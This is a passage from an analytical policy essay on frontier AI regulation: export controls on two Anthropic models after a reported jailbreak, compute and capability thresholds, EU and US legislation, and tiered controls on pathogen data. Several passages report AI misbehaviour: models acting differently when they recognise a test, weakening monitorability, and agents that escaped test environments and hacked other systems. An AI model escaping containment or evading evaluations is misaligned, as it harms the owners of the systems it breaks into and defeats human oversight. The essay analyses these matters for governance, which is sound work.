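Lutnick did not explain why these two models posed that risk, or why a risk tied to particular countries justified keeping the models from citizens of every other foreign country, including US allies. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by NewsTimes, says he gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary.

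David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, made the government's case in public. According to his account, reported in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a jailbreak, or a way around Fable's safeguards. Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

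Anthropic considered the finding minor and reported that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. In one case the researchers had also got Fable to write code demonstrating an attack, but every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. If Anthropic is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its claim was specific enough for others to check. The government's better argument is that a more serious jailbreak of Fable 5 might have released the abilities of Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model. By Anthropic's own description, Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Officials could reasonably worry when someone got past any of the safeguards separating the two. But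 the reported technique did not give access to those abilities, so it was weak evidence for shutting down a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. DW reports that the company had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively.

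### Whether using a model is an export

Export law assumes that something moves from one person or place to another. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a model's weights can stay on an American server while people around the world use its capabilities. A customer in Brazil who asks Fable a question receives an answer but never sees the weights or source code.

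There are at least three things the government could treat as the export:

| What crosses the border | Argument for controlling it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anyone with enough computing power can run the model from them | Ordinary users never receive them |
| A dangerous answer | It may be information needed to develop or use a controlled item | The June letter named the models, not particular answers or items |
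| Access to the model | Users may copy its abilities by asking it many questions | BIS has long treated remote use of software as outside its rules |

The third argument is about distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. Anthropic has warned that Chinese developers do this to its models, which makes it harder for the company to dismiss the concern. But the *Harvard Law Review* essay makes a strong comparison with ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules on deemed exports expressly exclude that version. If sharing it doesn't count as releasing the source code, even though someone could laboriously reconstruct that code, it is hard to see why sharing a model's answers should count as releasing the model.

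Earlier official positions also weaken the government's claim. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS said that remote access to software is not an export if the user doesn't receive the technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring such access under export control. Rozenshtein infers that legislators thought existing law did not cover it. The January 2025 rule also did not restrict API access.

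The second argument fits the danger better. If a model writes working code for breaking into a power station, that code is what an attacker needs and may meet the legal definition of technology. But a control on dangerous answers would not justify blocking a foreign customer who wants help with a spreadsheet, unless the company's filters were too poor to tell the two requests apart. The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the filters were good enough to do this.

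The *Harvard Law Review* essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software, because so many people used Fable. This argument seems weaker than the one about access, because the exclusion requires that people be free to copy the software or pass it on, and the public could only use the model.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. The department withdrew the order a week later.

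### Discretion without a written standard

Even if the department had the authority, other developers could not tell from its letter whether their models would be restricted too. Readers of the chip rule can calculate whether a new chip will need a licence, but readers of the June letter learn only that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 needed one. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

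On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick to explain the standard by June 26. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether the capability was unique to Anthropic's models, whether officials had tested other models in the same way, and what would persuade the department to lift the order. A letter to Anthropic on June 26 said safeguards were now adequate for some users, but Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

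Without a criterion, nobody can say whether the government was wrong to issue the order or wrong to leave other models alone. The lack of a criterion also invites suspicion about the government's motives, because the administration and Anthropic were already in a dispute over military uses of AI. Just Security reports speculation that officials had singled the company out. A published test that Fable failed and its competitors passed would have answered that speculation.

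Some discretion can be justified. A threshold written in 2025 could not have anticipated a particular jailbreak, and drafting a new rule takes months. An "is informed" letter takes effect immediately, which is valuable if the danger is real. Officials also needed that flexibility for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fit the thresholds.

But a letter can state a criterion. Lutnick could have named the ability that worried him, the test that showed it, and the result that would end the restriction. Mayer Brown suggests a more formal option, a temporary control number that BIS can use while it decides how to classify something new. Once officials had identified the technical features of concern, they could publish them under that number so that every developer could check its own models against them.

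Anthropic has proposed judging how serious a jailbreak is by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker would need, and how easily others could find it. The first criterion would have addressed the main disagreement in June. Anthropic is drafting the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies, so the government would need its own people to score jailbreaks.

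*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, reports that officials finalised their next set of rules, a "voluntary framework" for advanced models, in early August but declined to publish it. Developers outside the discussions can't prepare for a review if they don't know what it tests.

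## Compute, tested capability and use as triggers for AI

When the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, it gave no test other developers could apply to their own models. Laws written for AI usually include one, and it rarely depends on how sensitive the data is. They apply to models based on the computing power used in training, what the model can do in tests, or what the finished system is used for. A team learns these facts at different times, which limits what a review can still change.

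| Trigger | When the team knows the answer | What a review can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, from the plan | Whether and how to train the model |
| Tested capability | Late in training or afterwards | Release, safeguards and access |
| Use | When someone chooses a task, often after release | That particular use |

### Counting operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce any Europe-wide risks the model poses, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, unless it persuades the Commission that the model is an exception.

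California's threshold is ten times higher. Its statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. New York uses the same number, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

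Developers usually estimate the operations with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

For each token, the model multiplies by each weight and adds the result, which takes two operations per weight. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

In 2024, Meta released a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold but less than half of California's.

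A regulator can check such an estimate against the hardware. Meta reported using 30.84 million hours of H100 chip time, and an H100 can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At full speed, the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations, enough to exceed California's threshold. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and the formula implies that Meta's chips ran at about 35% of their maximum speed. An inspector who knew only the chip hours could therefore be wrong by a factor of about three.

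### What the count misses

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so only those count in the formula. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about a third of the EU's threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about six times as many operations to train, yet DeepSeek-V3 beat it on many standard tests.

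Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, if a model took 10^26 operations to train, a developer could match it two years later with about an eighth as many. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, dispute how widely this applies. They found that most of the gains came from methods that help more as models get larger, and that small models had improved much more slowly.

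In early 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported matching OpenAI's GPT-2 with about three hours of training that cost $73. He estimated that training the original in 2019 cost about $43,000. The cost therefore fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year, though some of the drop came from cheaper computing rather than from training with fewer operations.

Small specialised models also fall below California's threshold. Evo 2, a 2025 model of DNA, has 40 billion weights and took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations to train, about 2% of the threshold. The drug-design model that Urbina and colleagues used to search for poisons was far smaller. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but California's definition covers only general-purpose models.

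Distillation can give a model abilities that took far more computing to develop in another model. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned an existing model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its much larger R1 model. The smaller model then solved 72.6% of the problems from a difficult mathematics competition. The same original model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it with extensive reinforcement learning instead.

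The EU's count includes the computing used to generate synthetic training data, but that is tiny compared with the computing used to train the model that generates it. The New York State Senate's original bill addressed distillation more directly by also covering any model made by distilling a frontier model. California's definition has no such clause. Distillation is common enough to matter. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That figure measures the scale of the copying, but not how much ability the developers gained from it.

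A model can also become more capable after training if it gets more computing power while it works. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured this in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026). It had agents attack simulated networks and varied how many tokens they could use per attempt. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved their results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Training compute stayed the same. Software built around a model, such as tools and instructions for splitting up a task, has a similar effect. AISI considers this software a key factor in recent progress, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

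A fixed compute threshold covers more models as developers spend more on training. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Many of these will be ordinary by then, so the same threshold can flag more models that don't need oversight and miss more that do. Kumar and Manning expect that a threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run would select only about 14 to 16 new models a year. However, a model that was dangerous last year is still dangerous after other developers train larger ones.

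### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, acknowledge many of these limits. They would use compute only to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and would use other evidence to decide what precautions the developer must take. A developer has to plan and pay for its computing in advance, so it knows whether a model will cross the threshold before there is a model to test.

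This defence suits the EU's rule fairly well. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its test results, for example, or the number of businesses using it. It can also change the threshold. California's rule is less flexible. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), legislators narrowed the bill to exclude models below the threshold and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers it covers. A state department can recommend new definitions, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

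Even a good national filter would select almost no projects at a university or hospital. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes 4.8 × 10^17 operations by the formula, about 200 million times fewer than California's threshold. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code also took little computing, yet it made the model hostile in unrelated conversations. An institution could also count the computing used to train the original model, but then it would select every project that uses a leading model, including those that summarise meeting notes.

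*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, by Ball and Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating selected companies rather than selected models, for instance based on how much a company spends on AI research. This would cover a company's small models and internal experiments along with its largest model, and leave out a business that trains one large but harmless model. But it would not address a small group that distils a dangerous ability into a cheap model.

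*Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a law paper on counting operations, lists other possible measures: scores on standard tests, revenue, number of users, types of use and number of weights. A regulator could know the revenue and the planned number of weights before training, but neither is a good guide to what the model will be able to do.

### Testing what a model can do

A capability threshold describes a dangerous ability and requires precautions once a model has it. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which a model reaches if it could meaningfully help people with only basic relevant training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits to having adequate safeguards before releasing such a model. At a further threshold, "Critical", the safeguards must be in place during development.

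Developers use exams, simulated tasks and trials with people to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. In one of Anthropic's trials, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only ordinary internet access scored 25% on average, while those who could also use Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Because the trial compares people with and without the model, it comes closer to measuring the added danger than a biology exam would. But someone with a good written plan would still have much to do before they had a working weapon.

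Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not determine from its tests whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. That was sensible, since the alternative was to treat an unclear result as a pass.

Tests can find hazards that nobody would infer from the training data, as the restricted cryptographic weaknesses show. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 advanced systems over two years, on subjects including cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* adds that AISI tests systems before and after release.

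Some rules define capability by comparison with other models. According to the Center for American Progress, the Trump administration's unpublished framework covers models that match or exceed the abilities of today's most advanced ones. The EU defines "high-impact capabilities" in much the same way. Such a comparison keeps up with progress without anyone having to revise a number. However, it can exclude a model that could still help someone build a weapon, simply because competitors have overtaken it, so a fixed description of the dangerous ability is better for misuse.

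### Where tests fall short

By the time a team can test a model fully, someone could steal its weights, or the developer could already be using it internally. For example, a test required only before public release would have come too late to prevent the Medicare breach. Caputo and colleagues therefore recommend sorting models into risk tiers repeatedly, from before the main training run until after release. The first sorting would rely on estimates of what the model will be able to do.

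They also warn that capability tests give only a lower bound. A tester who fails to get a model to do something has not shown that nobody can. In AISI's cyberattack tests, a team that stopped at 10 million tokens would have underestimated what the same model could do with 100 million. Testers can reduce the error by using generous limits and good tools, and by first fine-tuning the model to remove its safeguards. All of this costs money, and a developer that wants to release its model has little reason to keep looking for a worse result.

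A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that, in one automated check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it might be in a test in about 13% of conversations. Monitoring a model in use could catch some problems later, but this is getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported in December that many of the properties that let AISI monitor advanced models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

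Even an accurate capability test leaves out who will use the model and where. Caputo and colleagues want risk assessments to include the abilities of likely attackers and the defences they would face. A model that helps novices find flaws in old software is more dangerous to a hospital that rarely updates its computers than to a bank that updates them every night.

Developers choose most of these thresholds themselves. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus for laws that require developers to write and publish their safety frameworks. California's law requires this of the largest developers, and it uses a compute threshold to determine which models they must then assess for capabilities. Publication lets outsiders notice when a company weakens a promise, but it doesn't ensure that the promise was adequate. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for instance, allows the company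 to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### Selecting by use

The EU's AI Act also has a list of high-risk uses, which applies regardless of how much computing a system took. The list covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as public benefits and credit
- law enforcement
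- migration and border control
- courts and elections

Systems that serve as safety components in certain regulated products, such as machinery, are also high-risk. The Act will require providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check their data quality, keep records and allow for human oversight.

A use list can catch projects that data classes miss, such as a tool that ranks job applicants from their public web pages. The EU's list would cover that tool, but Pittsburgh's data rule would not. The EU also lets a provider conclude that a system in one of the list's eight areas is not high-risk because it only does a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting incoming documents. The provider must record its reasons, and it can't use this exception if the system profiles people.

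The US government has a similar test for its own agencies. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, calls an AI use "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Data sensitivity comes into this definition only indirectly, because effects on strategic assets also count, and those assets include information the government has marked as sensitive or classified.

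"Principal basis" is open to interpretation. An agency could argue that a score is only one of several things an officer considers, even if officers nearly always follow it. Obermeyer and colleagues' hospital study is a reason to be cautious about that argument, because doctors who could overrule the algorithm corrected only a small part of its bias. Agencies also judge for themselves whether a score is the principal basis for their decisions.

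A general-purpose model has no fixed use for a reviewer to look up. The same model can write a school timetable and screen job applicants. The EU therefore holds a company that puts such a model to a high-risk use responsible as the system's provider. This is reasonable for hiring or credit, where the company knows what decision it wants to make. It works less well when the danger is what a user might ask the model to do, or what an agent might do by itself. The Medicare agent's task, for example, was research into public spending on medicine, which is not on any list of high-risk uses.

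The EU's Act also excludes systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, which would probably have exempted the drug-design exercise. In the United States, the memorandum lets agencies run limited pilot projects without the usual precautions for high-impact AI. Such exemptions avoid paperwork for early experiments, most of which affect nobody. But they are suitable only if the experiment stays inside the laboratory, and an agent with an internet connection can act outside it.

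### Does the EU exemption cover the agent incidents?

That assumption is now the subject of a legal argument in Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says that the Commission asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

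The lawyers can rely on clear text in the Act, which excludes purely scientific systems as well as research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. An unreleased agent in an internal test seems to fit the second exclusion.

Under the same provision, the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing narrowly, as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, partly to check that it meets the Act's requirements. If a company's agent escaped from a simulated environment and broke into another organisation's computer, the agent would be acting in the real world, but the company could argue that it never intended to run such a trial.

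The Commission has a better argument in the rules for the most capable general-purpose models. These require developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, release or use. If everything before release were exempt, the word "development" would have very little effect. An investigator could also ask whether the company had already released the model when the incident happened. If it had, the testing did not come before release. The exemption looks strongest for an experimental model that the company never puts on the European market.

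Even if the Commission wins, its rules would apply because the models are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. A smaller developer whose agent escaped in the same way might be exempt from the Act, though it could face prosecution under ordinary hacking laws.

### The bills before Congress

Three proposals in the US Congress would combine several triggers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up tests for advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ in how a model comes to be blocked.

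| Proposal | Which models or developers it covers | What could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties based on revenue and spending | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | The most advanced AI | Failure to get approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | "Frontier" AI | Failure to meet government safety standards, or unacceptable danger |

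The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, has the most detailed coverage rules. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version, the Act uses compute to decide whether a developer is covered, and revenue and AI spending to decide how strictly. A developer must publish a safety framework and undergo annual audits if it has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. Only a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also hire an independent organisation to assess its precautions continuously.

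A test that requires both revenue and spending can miss well-funded companies that have no revenue. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a forum post about a different federal draft, gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which has more than $3 billion in funding and no revenue. Under the July FRONTIER Act, such a company could train a model using far more than 10^26 operations and avoid the framework and audits, although it would still have to report critical safety incidents and publish information about any model it deployed. Spending alone would be a better test, because a company can build a dangerous model without having customers.

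The July version would also let the regulator raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Raising it would reduce false alarms as large training runs become common, but covering models that reach the same abilities with less computing would require a lower threshold or a different trigger. A Senate bill from September 2025 is stricter about changes. The energy secretary could propose a replacement for its 10^26 definition, but Congress would have to approve it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

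Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. His press release, carried by Targeted News Service, says the Act targets "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". The Act would create a licensing system in which independent organisations test models and developers need approval before release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the SAFE AI Act sponsors' announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, likewise refers to frontier models without giving a number.

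The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release, which makes it the best suited of the three to incidents like the Medicare breach. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, so rapid improvement could trigger restrictions before any model reached a particular level.

These proposals rely heavily on tested capability, so they need enough skilled testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned, in discussing an earlier blueprint, that a testing requirement is effective only if the federal testing agency can keep pace with every major release. It suggested that, with only about five leading laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry. The SAFE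 AI Act also relies on government testing, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If the trend that Ho and colleagues measured continues, a developer will by then need less than a quarter of today's computing to reach the same performance.

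## Classifying data by what it enables a model to do

Rules based on compute, capability or use mostly don't depend on what data a model was trained on. Bloomfield and colleagues would again use data to decide which projects need oversight, but they define "sensitive" differently. Their Biosecurity Data Levels rank a dataset by the dangerous abilities a model could gain from it. A hospital's psychiatric records would be at level 0, the lowest, while laboratory measurements of a virus could be at level 4 even if they included no patient data. An institution would therefore still need its privacy classes alongside the new levels.

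The proposal grew out of a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026, *Scaling Laws*). Axios reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework, but Bloomfield and colleagues say those researchers endorsed the general idea of data controls, and that the five levels are a first attempt to design them.

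### The five levels

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who could use the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of particular concern | Anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users with managed access |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics reach new hosts, persist or escape detection | Users with accredited identities |
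| 3 | What makes viruses that infect people spread, cause severe disease, or resist immunity or treatment | Users with approval for a particular use |
| 4 | What could make a potential pandemic virus worse than its known natural forms | Users who pass screening beforehand |

The vast majority of biological data would be at level 0 and stay open. The level names resemble laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are unrelated, so level 4 data need not come from a level 4 laboratory. Levels 1 to 4 cover only viruses, so the public toxicity data behind the drug-design exercise would be at level 0.

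The technical controls increase with the level. At level 1, the data's holder would log who opens it, limit how much each user can download, and watch for unusual behaviour. Level 2 would add physical security keys and hidden marks that help officials trace a leaked copy. At levels 3 and 4, the data would sit in a trusted research environment like those that hold health records. A team that trains a model there on the most hazardous data should not be able to take the weights away.

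Some of these controls are not ready. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that hidden marks may not survive editing, and that nobody has good records of normal use, which are needed to spot abnormal use. Existing research environments have worked for health statistics but are unproven for large AI training runs, which need far more computing power.

### Who would assign a level

The lead researcher would propose a level before collecting any data, and a trained committee at the institution or in the region would check it by a fixed deadline. Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board, which would write the rules and review the most worrying experiments itself. Researchers could appeal. Privately funded laboratories would also have to comply, which most US biosecurity policies have not required.

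The first review therefore takes place in the laboratory that produces the data. AI developers would encounter the system only when they asked for restricted data, so a team that used only level 0 data would never encounter it.

Bloomfield and colleagues want rules that leave little room for local judgement. They criticise earlier US policies for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious. Yet they use the same phrase to define levels 1 to 4, which cover data "reasonably anticipated to enable an AI system to learn" something. They know these definitions are unfinished, and want the Board to convert them into specific virus families, properties and quantities of data. A laboratory could then look up how its dataset is classified, much as an exporter does for a chip.

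Someone would still have to predict what models can learn from each kind of data. The 2026 biosecurity policy leaves a similar prediction to the scientist who wants to run the experiment. A single board would be better placed to make the prediction, because it could apply one answer to every laboratory and correct it when new evidence arrives.

### What happened when developers left viruses out

The best evidence that particular data matters comes from ESM3, a model of proteins. Before training the version they planned to release openly, its developers removed about 10.6 million protein sequences that resembled viral proteins or came from organisms on the US list of select agents. They also removed keywords connected with viruses and toxins. For comparison, they trained a second model on unfiltered data with the same amount of computing.

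| Test | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Predicting the effects of mutations in other proteins | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Predicting the structure of viral proteins | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The first two rows give the correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation. A score of 0.17 is about what a simple method achieves using only how often one protein building block generally replaces another. On this test, the filtering removed nearly everything the model had learned about the viruses while barely reducing its performance on other proteins.

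The third row, an accuracy score from 0 to 1, gives less support for controlling abilities through data. The filtered model predicted the structure of viral proteins almost as well as the unfiltered one, presumably because it had learned enough from other proteins. Leaving out the same data had a large effect on one ability and a small effect on another, so a board would have to test each ability separately.

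Even the unfiltered model did worse on viral proteins than on others. *Intrinsic dataset features drive mutational effect prediction by protein language models* found the same weakness in two related models, using 41 sets of measurements on viral proteins and 33 on proteins from cells. A filtered model's low score on viral proteins is therefore poor evidence that filtering worked unless it can be compared with an unfiltered model's score.

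The evidence from Evo 2, the DNA model, has this problem. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. According to ScienceBlog, the model then did no better than chance at certain tasks involving those viruses. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* reports that when researchers asked the model to generate such viruses, it produced only random DNA. These results compare Evo 2 with chance, not with an otherwise identical model trained on the excluded genomes, so they show that Evo 2 lacked the ability but don't measure how much the exclusion reduced it.

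Later training can restore some of what a developer left out, which is why Bloomfield and colleagues want to control the data as well as the models.

### Filtering the text that language models read

Developers can do something similar with general-purpose language models by removing hazardous documents before pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents this as a tamper-resistant safeguard for open-weight models. The usual safeguard is to train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but the model may still have the knowledge, and anyone who has the weights can try to train the refusal away. An attacker has less to uncover if the model never learned the material.

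Filtering doesn't stop a model from using a document that someone pastes into its prompt or that an agent finds on the web, so it protects better against a model working from memory than against an agent with a search engine. It also requires developers to decide which documents are hazardous. Jassi Pannu, one of the researchers behind the data levels, told Axios that there is no expert-backed guidance on which biological data poses a meaningful risk, so some developers make their best guess and leave out viral data. An agreed set of levels would help them even if no law required their use.

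### The 2023 order's lower line for biology

The US government has already tried setting different compute thresholds for different kinds of training data. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

Biological models are small compared with chatbots, so the lower threshold of 10^23 operations suited them. The largest version of ESM3 took about 1.1 × 10^24 operations to train, or 11 times that threshold, and Evo 2 took about 22 times the threshold. Both models were far below the higher threshold of 10^26. The open version of ESM3 took only about 2.7 × 10^21 operations, so it would have fallen below both thresholds.

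However, the order treated all biological sequences alike. A large model of crop genomes would have had to be reported just like a large model of human viruses, and leaving out dangerous viruses, as Evo 2's developer did, would not have exempted a model. A small model trained entirely on hazardous measurements could have stayed below the reporting threshold. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, so there was little time to see how the threshold worked in practice.

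The order also asked the National Academies to study AI and biosecurity. *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* describes the request as covering the national security implications of datasets that the government owns or pays for, especially those about pathogens. According to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), the Academies' 2025 report treats new datasets as an early sign of what models will soon be able to do, but recommends monitoring and investment over broad restrictions. Monitoring would give officials some warning, but would not let them take back a dataset that had already spread.

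### When ordinary sequences are enough

Bloomfield and colleagues say the data levels depend on the assumption that a model's abilities stay close to the information in its data. They worry most about functional data, which are measurements that connect a virus's genes to what the virus does. They think such data is especially useful to a model because the complexity of cells and bodies makes it hard to predict a virus's behaviour from its sequence alone.

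But they also point out that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences, without functional data. If large models can generalise from ordinary sequences to dangerous properties, restricting functional data would achieve much less, and the levels would need revision.

Newer work makes this possibility harder to dismiss. The New York Times (2026) reported in August that scientists at the Arc Institute in California had taught AI to recognise patterns in natural DNA and used it to create new kinds of viruses. ScienceBlog describes designs for viruses that attack bacteria. Sixteen of them, about 5.6%, multiplied and suppressed the target bacteria while sparing unrelated strains. A virus that infects bacteria is far simpler to study than one that infects people, and the scientists had to make and test the designs to find the few that worked. The result shows that a model can use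 sequences to design working viruses, but not that sequences would be enough for a human pathogen.

### Outbreaks and open science

Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak, because sharing data quickly then brings large benefits to public health. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), the *Science* version, would let expert panels make this exception.

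*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia academic who admires the proposal, asks how it would have worked in January 2020. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new virus on January 10. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attached to human cells, and vaccine developers were using the results before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that research would probably have fallen under level 3 or 4. Even the first genome would have been level 1 by definition.

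A panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. The exception would work better if it started automatically, for instance when a country reports an unexplained cluster of disease, and the panel met afterwards to decide whether to end it. This would sometimes release data about a virus that turned out to threaten few people, and nobody could recall that data. But such mistakes would be rare, while a slow panel would cause delay in every serious outbreak.

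Critics also worry about how restrictions would affect ordinary research. The same academic, in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), notes that university promotion committees reward researchers for releasing their work openly and may give little credit for a controlled release that costs money to maintain. That comment was about AI tools, but laboratories deciding what to do with their data have much the same incentives. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that NIH's committees for genetic data can take months to decide on a request and that scientists find some decisions arbitrary. Fixed deadlines and appeals would help if the committees had enough staff.

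They also offer supporters of open science something in return. If the most hazardous data is well guarded, publishing the weights of biological models is less worrying, because a stranger who downloads a model would lack the data needed to make it dangerous. Whether this is a good trade depends on how well the data is guarded.

### Labels for data and labels for tools

Other proposals classify the finished tool. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, would match checks on users to the risk of the tool they want. According to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, the framework has four risk levels, and the checks also depend on whether users receive the weights or only send requests to the developer's server. If users only send requests, the developer can monitor use of the tool and keep its safeguards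 in place.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) goes further by basing risk on capability, access and possible consequences together, so the same capability can fall into different tiers in different settings. *From capability uplift to capability governance* similarly considers what data, models and other components can do in combination. Both approaches are more realistic than giving a dataset a fixed label, because a level 3 dataset is more worrying in a project that will publish its model than in one that will delete it.

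But the team may not have decided who will use the model when the reviewer first sees the project. The two kinds of label can be combined, with the data's level determining which projects get a review and the reviewers then asking about the tool and its users.

### Three conditions

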